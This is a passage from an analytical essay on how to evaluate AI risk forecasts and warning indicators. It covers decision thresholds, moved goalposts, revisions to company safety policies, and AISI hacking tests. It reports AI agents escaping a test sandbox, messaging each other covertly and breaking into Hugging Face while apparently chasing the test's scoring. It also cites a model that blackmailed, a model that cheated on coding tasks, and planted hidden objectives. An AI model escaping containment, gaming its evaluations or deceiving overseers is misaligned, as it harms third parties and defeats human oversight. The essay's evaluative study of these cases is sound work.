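Nobody can calculate *w* for an unprecedented event. Kaur shows that it can't come from the test alone, because a harmful type of request could be very rare in the test and very common in real use. Without some assumption linking the two, a clean test puts no limit on harm after release. A tester can at least give results for several values of *w* and the evidence for each. Successful blind tests in new settings, of which Howe had three, support a higher value. Howe's failure to transfer alarm thresholds between arithmetic and handwritten digits counts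 against it.

### Whether to act

Weather forecasters have a rule for acting on uncertain warnings, set out in *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014). If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*.

Suppose a group of banks could spend $20 million on backup systems that would reduce the damage from a $1 billion attack by $400 million. The backups are worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 5%, which is the $20 million cost divided by the $400 million in avoidable damage. With a 2% prior, the banks should not buy them. A warning taken at face value would raise the probability to 16% and justify the purchase. If there is an even chance that the tests are irrelevant, the decision depends on *u*, since 9.3% is above the threshold and 4.5% is below it.

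The rule can also show how good an indicator has to be. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that acting on warnings beats never acting only if

likelihood ratio > [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*],

where *r* is *C*/*L* and *s* is the prior. The banks need a ratio above 2.6. If their prior were 0.1%, they would need about 53, which even an indicator with a 90% hit rate could reach only with a false-alarm rate below 1.7%.

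When people disagree about the prior, working backwards from the threshold is often easier. With a ratio of 5 and a threshold of 5%, a warning justifies the backups for anyone whose prior was above about 1%. The banks then need to agree only on whether the prior was above 1%.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to tests that find no harmful answers. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be at the acceptable level or twice that level, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, a clean test must then shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. This takes 915 independent prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

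Minimising average loss makes sense for people who face many similar decisions and can absorb a bad result. Someone trying to avoid ruin should accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's example of a month of forecasts, a false-alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, but 23% was best for limiting unusually large losses.

The rule becomes much harder to use when the loss is enormous. Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that it requires a number for *L*, even where the loss includes human suffering. If a $20 million precaution could avert $100 trillion of damage, the threshold would be one in 5 million. Price defends the principle that worse outcomes deserve attention at lower probabilities, but discusses the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can justify almost any precaution by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities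 people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, and that decision makers should rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. This is a fair answer to someone who dismisses the risk without argument, but it helps less when experts themselves disagree by a factor of 100 or more.

Price suggests one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens humanity. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a rate is that low would take about 30 million cases without an event, too many to test. Someone could instead argue that the rate is that low, but the chance of a mistake in the argument would probably be much greater than one in 10 million.

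A partly validated indicator is most useful when a warning would raise the probability of the event above the threshold for acting. A $2 million measure that would avoid $200 million of damage is worth buying if the probability is above 1%, so banks that already put it at 2% should buy the measure without waiting for a warning.

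## Moved goalposts and warnings that nothing can refute

We can calculate what a test shows only if the claim stays the same while the results come in. People often change the claim after a disappointing result, by postponing the date, redefining the event or replacing the test. Some of these changes are justified, so readers need a way to tell corrections from excuses.

### Lakatos on revisions

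Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who built on Popper's work, thought scientists should not drop a good theory the first time it fails. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also strayed slightly, and Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain it. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the orbit without one.

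Both revisions were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because each predicted something new that observers could look for. Lakatos called a series of revisions *progressive* if it keeps predicting new facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate failed predictions, and he called a change *ad hoc* if it adds no new testable prediction.

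Suppose a model passes the test in the hacking claim and 18 months go by without a $1 billion attack. A forecaster who only extends the window to 36 months has made an ad hoc change. Another might say that criminals could not get hold of the model, and risk being wrong again by predicting that attacks costing over $10 million will triple within a year of a comparable model becoming downloadable.

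Some questions to ask about any revision:

- What result would count against the new version, and when will people know?
- Is there evidence for the change apart from the failure that prompted it?
- Did anyone raise the same objection before the result came in?
- Would the author have made the change if the result had gone the other way?
- Has the author recorded the old version as a miss?

### Tests that AI passed

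In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

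Hofstadter's change of mind was fairly defensible, although it looks like a classic case of moving the goalposts. His 1979 prediction was risky, and he admitted that it had failed. He also had separate evidence for changing his mind, because Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. A test can therefore prove to be a poor measure once a machine passes it. In people, skill at chess comes with many other abilities, and nobody could be sure that the same was true of machines until one played well. In 2023 Hofstadter said that the success of language models had shaken some of his core beliefs about machines, which he would not have said if he were merely protecting a conclusion.

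Whether an objection to the Turing test moves the goalposts depends largely on when the critic first held it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Some people replied that the test only measures how easily a machine can fool us. The philosopher Ned Block had made a similar objection in 1981, when he imagined a machine that passes by looking up stored replies. Critics who cited the test as proof of AI's limits until 2025 and then called it meaningless moved the goalposts, but those who had agreed with Block all along did not.

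In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing. Chollet wrote that passing "does not equate to achieving AGI" and pointed to easy puzzles that o3 still failed. He also made a new prediction, that o3 might score below 30% on a harder version while a smart person would score over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored about 3% on the new puzzles. His prediction about people was less successful, since the average tester scored 60%.

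AI models soon did well on the new version. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. Chollet has also suggested a general rule that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The rule needs a limit on how long people search for such a task, because otherwise a sceptic can always ask for more time.

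Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who switches from the first definition to the second can delay the date by 69 years without having learned anything about AI, and an AI company can announce AGI early by choosing an easier definition. Because progress is uneven, a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain.

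### Dates that passed

Some warnings about AI have also passed their deadlines without coming true. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and they still do. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that the remark had been too broad, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. It was fair to admit the error on timing, but his original advice was about a whole profession, and a claim about direction with no deadline can't be shown wrong by the passing of any date.

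OpenAI was clearer when one of its concerns lapsed. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, published a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right but lists some misses. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as he had forecast, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not appear. The propaganda miss matters most here because that prediction was the warning. Scott Alexander, who wrote the praise, also helped write *AI 2027*, so his assessment was not independent.

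*AI 2027* has drawn the charge of moving the goalposts. Internet of Bugs complains in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* that such forecasters "just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct". Kokotajlo did move the date. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes him as saying that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and reports his revised outlook as autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo added that 2027 had only ever been a central estimate.

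The charge is only partly fair, because the dates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had been more conservative from the start, reports that Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project also said in early 2026 what it would watch that year, and its scenario supplies figures to compare with the results:

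| Indicator | Scenario's figure for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue, at a yearly rate | $55 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion |
| Coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks long |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | 1.9 times |

Any of these predictions could turn out wrong, as Lakatos would ask. But they test only the pace of progress. The project expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether an AI takeoff would begin in 2027, so the scenario's most alarming claims would still be untested.

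Outsiders can help by making a vague forecast precise before its date arrives. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term precisely enough that the prediction could be shown to be wrong, and estimates about a 6% chance that it comes true. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but recommends adding intermediate predictions.

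### Companies that changed the rules

A company's promise to act when a model crosses a threshold depends on a forecast that the company will be able to tell when this happens and do what it promised.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to levels of AI ability. PC Gamer quotes the part that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment had covered pausing deployment as well as development.

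Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its quick biology tests, for example, could no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned towards competition and growth. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strongest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

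The first reason concerns the measure, and the other two concern how burdensome or feasible it is to comply with it. If a test can't separate dangerous models from safe ones, changing the test is a correction. If a company's rivals are pulling ahead, complying puts the company at a greater disadvantage. That may be a good reason to change a policy, but it isn't evidence about the risk and doesn't make the test less informative. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive gave this competitive reason, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

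Anthropic replaced the pause with other commitments that people can check. It promised risk reports every three to six months, outside review in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. One goal, which it could clearly fail to meet, is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do together. Another is to "implement a number of systematic measures" to make its model, Claude, follow its guidelines, and it is hard to see how it could fail at that. Most of these goals test whether Anthropic does the work it planned, and none restores an alert threshold that would require the company to stop.

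Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. In its defence, the company announced the change openly, admitted what had not worked and acted before reaching the higher levels. It has also published marked-up comparisons for the later revisions, of which it lists three by the end of May 2026. Because the policy changes this often, readers need the earlier wording to judge each revision.

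OpenAI changed what would happen after an alert. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. It also removed the risk of AI manipulating people from its framework and said it would handle that risk through terms of service and monitoring instead. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

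OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches "Critical", its highest alert level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached that level for hacking, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing some work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger safeguards, citing Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. That day OpenAI also said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. The company had released the model by 4 September, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good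 Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

To its credit, OpenAI did not avoid the alert by declaring that Astra fell short of the level. Whether it responded adequately is a separate question, which is harder to judge if a company rewrites its rules during an alert. The fairest standard is the rules in force when the alert began.

### Project RYaN

People can protect a claim by lowering the standard after a bad result, or by collecting only evidence that can support it. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Project RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear first strike, which Soviet leaders feared the West was planning. Officers in Western capitals watched for signs such as blood drives, lights on late in ministries and unusual numbers of parked cars, but no strike ever came.

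Much of what outsiders know about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. According to him, officers who did not believe in the threat still reported signs of it because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

The list of signs eventually grew to nearly 300. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about 15 would appear in a typical week, and there would almost never be a week with none. Fifteen signs would then be no reason for alarm, but they would look alarming to anyone who did not know the normal number. The KGB could have estimated that number by counting the signs that appeared in weeks without an attack, since each of those weeks was a negative case. It could also have decided in advance how many signs would justify an alert and what would count as evidence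 that no attack was coming.

Lists of AI incidents can have the same fault. As more people use AI and more journalists write about it, the number of reported incidents will rise even if AI is not becoming more dangerous. A rate, such as serious incidents per million hours of use, can at least go down.

RYaN also shows that a warning system can make its target event more likely. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Moscow wrongly told its officers abroad that American bases had gone on alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but Soviet leaders could have started the war that the indicators were meant to predict if they had acted on the false alarm.

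### "Nothing happened because we warned"

Forecasts about AI are *reflexive*, meaning that they can change what they predict. A warning is often meant to prevent the event it predicts, so when nothing happens, the forecaster can claim that the warning worked and critics can say that there was never any danger.

Safeguards can make a quiet period much weaker evidence against the hacking claim. Suppose that companies respond to a crossing with safeguards that prevent 80% of attacks. The chance of an attack then falls from 30% to 6% if the claim is right, and from 5% to 1% if the test is useless. The probability of a quiet window is 94% in the first case and 99% in the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.74 without the safeguards. A quiet window should therefore barely change anyone's belief in the claim.

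Better evidence comes from people who ignored the warning. Suppose that 100 banks install new defences and 100 similar banks don't. These are some possible results:

| Break-ins at protected banks | Break-ins at unprotected banks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | The danger was real and the defences worked |
| 12 | 12 | The danger was real but the defences did not work |
| 2 | 2 | The warning exaggerated the danger |

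What happens to the unprotected banks tests the warning, and comparing them with the protected banks tests the defences. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise similar. They may not be, because the banks most worried about attacks may buy protection first. Choosing at random which banks get the defences first would solve this. Even then, the defences might lead criminals to give up, which would help the unprotected banks too.

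The Year 2000 computer problem left evidence of this kind. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when 2000 arrived. The problem was real. Engineers found the faults in working systems, and they missed some. At one hospital in Sheffield, a date error gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed. It still suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated and that some of the spending was unnecessary.

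Someone who says that AI safeguards prevented a catastrophe should produce similar evidence. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used software to block requests that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Records of serious attempts that it stopped would support a claim of prevention, but a large total of blocked requests would not, because most may have come from curious or harmless users. Comparable models without safeguards provide another test. If anyone can download one and misuse still doesn't increase after several years, the claim that safeguards prevented a catastrophe becomes much weaker.

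### "Dangerous AI would give no warning"

Some people argue that a lack of warning signs is no comfort, because an AI system that wanted to take over and understood its situation would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Good behaviour would then not distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives, because companies train them repeatedly to sound friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise this reasoning in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the argument. They reply that the same reasoning could be used against anyone. For example, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe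 this without specific evidence. They conclude that a theory with no testable predictions about today's systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares are right to discount a model's claim to be friendly. If training makes a model say this whatever its aims are, the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But they also cite bad behaviour as evidence for their view, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. If they count bad behaviour as evidence of danger, they must also give some weight to its absence.

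Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and tests would reveal bad behaviour 40% of the time if it has them and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Bad behaviour should raise the probability to 80%, and good behaviour should lower it to 40%. The fall is smaller than the rise, so good behaviour can be weak evidence, but if bad behaviour raises the probability, good behaviour must lower it at least slightly.

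Barnett and colleagues make a similar mistake in the other direction. They say the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone now, but that people rarely, if ever, catch systems doing this. The book's argument, however, is about systems that become strong enough to win, and a weak system with dangerous aims might have good reason not to try. The lack of observed plots today is therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

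A stronger objection is that the line between weak and strong systems may not be sharp. If abilities rise gradually, there should be a long period in which AI can resist control sometimes but not always. Some systems would probably try and fail, and people could learn from those failures. A complete lack of warning would require either a very sudden jump in ability or dangerous systems that almost never act too early. The Hugging Face break-in makes the strictest version of the no-warning view harder to defend, because AI agents caused visible trouble well short of a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would be as easy to notice.

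Researchers can test the claim that calm signs prove nothing by measuring how often a dangerous system would look safe. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. If checks caught dangerous hidden aims three times out of four and never gave false alarms, a clean result would lower a 50% probability of such aims to 20%. If they caught only one in ten, a clean result would lower it to 47%. Four teams are far too few to establish the detection rate, and aims that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

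If the detection rate turns out to be very low, the no-warning view could still be true, but people could learn little about it from this indicator. The case would have to rest on other evidence, such as experiments on how training affects a model's aims. The statistician Haggstrom (2017) objects to demanding conclusive proof of only one of two rival views. In Haggstrom's example, one view is that superintelligence is out of reach before 2100, and the other is that it is within reach. Two critics had treated the first as true until someone built a superintelligence. An opponent could just as easily treat the second as true until someone proved that an obstacle made it impossible. Haggstrom contrasts this with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists had published detailed reasons for thinking this very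 unlikely, but nobody had done the same for AI.

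## A worked assessment of hacking tests as a warning of large AI-run attacks

The hacking claim gives a 30% chance of an AI-run attack costing over $1 billion within 18 months of a model beating a simulated company network, and 5% otherwise. The claim still needs to specify which network, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several.

### The indicator's history

AISI's small network, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that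 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished more often. The newer version also successfully attacked a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

AISI meanwhile built harder networks. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest network, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that Zero Energy had taken five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

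The last column below gives the success rates compatible with each result, using 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals:

| Network | Model | Runs completed | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

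On the small network, only the newer version reached the claim's threshold of half the runs. But both versions' intervals include 50%, so ten runs are too few to tell whether either version really reached it. The Zero Energy results don't have this uncertainty.

### What the missing defenders leave out

No one defended either network. AISI said in April that the small one also lacked defensive software and didn't penalise models for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy is more realistic, with automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems respond to alerts (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI already knew about this gap in February 2025, when *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of older hacking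 tests.

The tests therefore don't measure whether a model can stay unnoticed and carry on after defenders respond, both of which a real attack requires. This makes them worse at separating strong models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would have a 45% chance of surviving to the end, and one lasting 42.6 hours would have an 11% chance. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how two models with perfect scores could differ fourfold in their chance of success against a monitored network. Later models could also become much more dangerous by getting faster while their scores stayed at 100%.

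Other features of Zero Energy made it easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

Some differences from real networks could make the test either easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A larger network takes longer to search, but it also has employees to trick and old machines to exploit. AISI adds that the models could do better with improved software around them, a bigger budget or a human guiding them.

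A second measure gives the same ranking as AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the two models was larger on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. All-or-nothing scoring probably accounts for some of that apparent jump.

The ranking is less stable when the software around the models changes. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy tested the models on a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap piece of software closed the gap. A forecaster who tracks only models without added tools could overlook a weaker model that has good ones.

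AISI's tests are good evidence that a model can take over a network nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that it can take over one with a competent security team.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a stand-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unintended way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the enormous record, and warns that these agents were often unreliable.

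OpenAI reports that its agents first reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and copied four private collections of code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking anyone. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion.

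The break-in is a fair stand-in for one part of the target event, because AI agents found a way into a real company's systems with no human directing the attack. It represents the rest poorly, because the model that carried out most of the break-in was a research prototype that no criminal could use, its usual safeguards were off, and the agents weren't trying to cause losses.

The event also can't count as a properly scored success, because nobody had named this kind of event as a test of AISI's scores before it happened. A forecaster could use such events in future tests, for example by counting every case in which AI agents take over live systems at a company that hasn't agreed to a test.

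If it did count, AISI's April report came 10 to 13 weeks before the agents reached the internet. The lead time would be shorter if measured from the later result that passed the claim's threshold. Even so, the warning was a poor guide to which models would be involved. AISI's results did not cover the research prototype. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later failed every run on Zero Energy, the hardest network, so its score there would have given no warning.

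OpenAI had more specific signs. On 8 May an agent tried to get around the limits on its internet access and failed. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It shut the service down and restarted the hacking tests two days later. These near misses gave as much as two months' notice of almost exactly what happened, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Their false-alarm rate is unknown, though, because nobody has published how often similar behaviour leads to nothing.

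In a milder case, agents in one of AISI's own hacking tests acted against real people and organisations, but AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, DataCentreNews UK reports.

### Other events and the missing negative cases

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes two more events that could serve in a backtest, although the firm has a commercial interest in the threat:

| Event | Had a model already finished an AISI network? | Score for the indicator |
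|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign run almost entirely by AI, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 | No | Miss |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Yes, the small one | Hit |
| Suspected Chinese operations against government bodies in an Asian country, August 2026 | Yes, the small one | Hit, if the reports are right |

Once a model has beaten a network, the alarm stays on, and every later event counts as a hit. Two hits out of three would be a respectable record for an alarm that could switch off, but this one has changed state only once, so its two hits amount to little more than one. Someone who had simply predicted in April that AI attacks would soon become more common would have the same record.

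AI ran most of a real campaign at least five months before any model finished AISI's small network. Passing a network test is therefore not strictly necessary for AI-run attacks, at least when people choose the targets and step in at important moments.

Useful negative cases are even scarcer. The many months before April 2026 with no warning and no known AI-run attack are weak evidence, because any measure that rises over time would appear accurate on them. We need to know how often a crossing is followed by a full 18 months without a billion-dollar attack, and no window that opened in or after April 2026 can close before October 2027. The closest case is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question, which closed without a qualifying attack, but less than three months of its period came after AISI's April report.

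A test like Howe's trap language, using a model trained heavily on simulated networks, could produce negative cases sooner, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Whether the Binance theft counts

In October 2026 thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. The loss is six times the claim's threshold and the theft came within 18 months of the first crossing, so the only doubt is how much of the work AI did.

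The attack was arguably AI-run. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the thieves hijacked an AI tool. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) describes the money disappearing within minutes, and the thieves then moved it through thousands of apparently automated transactions. If the hijacked tool carried out the decisive steps, AI turned a break-in into a record loss.

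The case that humans ran the theft is stronger. Futurism's report also describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews. According to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop early on. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* in November that the only new element was the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. Ordinary scripts can also move stolen money automatically.

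The theft doesn't count under the claim's rule, which requires a public finding that AI agents did most of the work. In its statement, the FBI blamed North Korea but did not attribute any of the work to AI.

The case still shows that the rule does not explain how to measure that share. Suppose investigators divide the theft into ten steps, from the first preparations to the final transfer, and the AI tool carried out two. AI's share is then 20%. If they count only the three steps on the last day, and these include both of the tool's steps, its share is 67% and the same theft counts as AI-run. The rule should therefore count every step from preparation to loss, and attribute to AI any step that an AI tool performed for the attackers, even if the victim owned the tool.

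If the theft counted, someone who began undecided about the claim would now give it a probability of 86%. Otherwise, the window stays open.

### The mechanism, link by link

Jackson and colleagues describe AI capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Five conditions must hold before the capability shown by a high score on a network test leads to a billion-dollar loss.

Capability has been tested. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can get into a real company's live systems, and Irregular's results on real systems suggest that newer models are better at this kind of work.

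**Access has been partly tested.** Criminals would have to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such requests on Astra and the results were independent, at least one would get through 59% of the time. A complete attack would need many more successful requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts that it considers risky. The access link would become much stronger if anyone could download a comparable model.

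**Intent has been partly tested.** The spying campaigns suggest that some governments are willing to let AI run an operation, and the Binance theft shows that some attackers want billions. It is less clear whether ordinary criminals will use AI this way. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals do no more work than they must and that years-old software flaws still work well for them. In September, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws, but expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job.

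**The effect of defences is assumed.** The network tests had no active defenders. Hugging Face had its everyday defences, but one break-in can't show how often such defences fail. Defenders can use the same models, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the British government testing them for this purpose. OpenAI says the monitoring in its public products would have flagged the July attack as unsafe, but that monitoring was not running.

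**The scale of loss is assumed.** The Binance theft shows that hackers can cause a loss of this size, but no public investigation has found that AI agents did most of the work in causing one. A break-in can also end with little damage if the attackers find nothing valuable or the victim recovers quickly.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses SaferAI's method to put numbers on the whole chain in nine attack scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, and a single expert checked the AI-generated estimates for implausible values. Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, say that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate such models properly. The estimates are useful for finding weak links, but they don't test whether an assumed link holds.

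### Verdicts and a likelihood ratio

The verdicts below are the author's own:

| Step | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the claim | Passes after two repairs | It must name the network and fix how to measure AI's share |
| Construct validity | Partly passes | The tests measure attacks on unwatched networks, and results depend on the software around the model |
| Stand-in outcomes | Partly passes | Hugging Face tests ability but not access, intent or loss |
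| Backtest | Too little evidence | One miss, two hits chosen in hindsight, and no completed window after a warning |
| Tipping-point signals | Does not apply | A test score is not a record of how a system recovers from shocks |
| Controlled experiments | Not done | No published test on a model trained to beat simulated networks |
| Mechanism | Incomplete | One link is tested, two are partly tested and two are assumed |
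| Registered predictions | Not done | No known forecast, made in advance, ties AISI's scores to losses |
| Counting | Very weak | The alarm has switched on once, and nobody has measured its false-alarm rate |
| Revisions | Needs care | Forecasters could keep switching to a harder network unless they score the old claim first |

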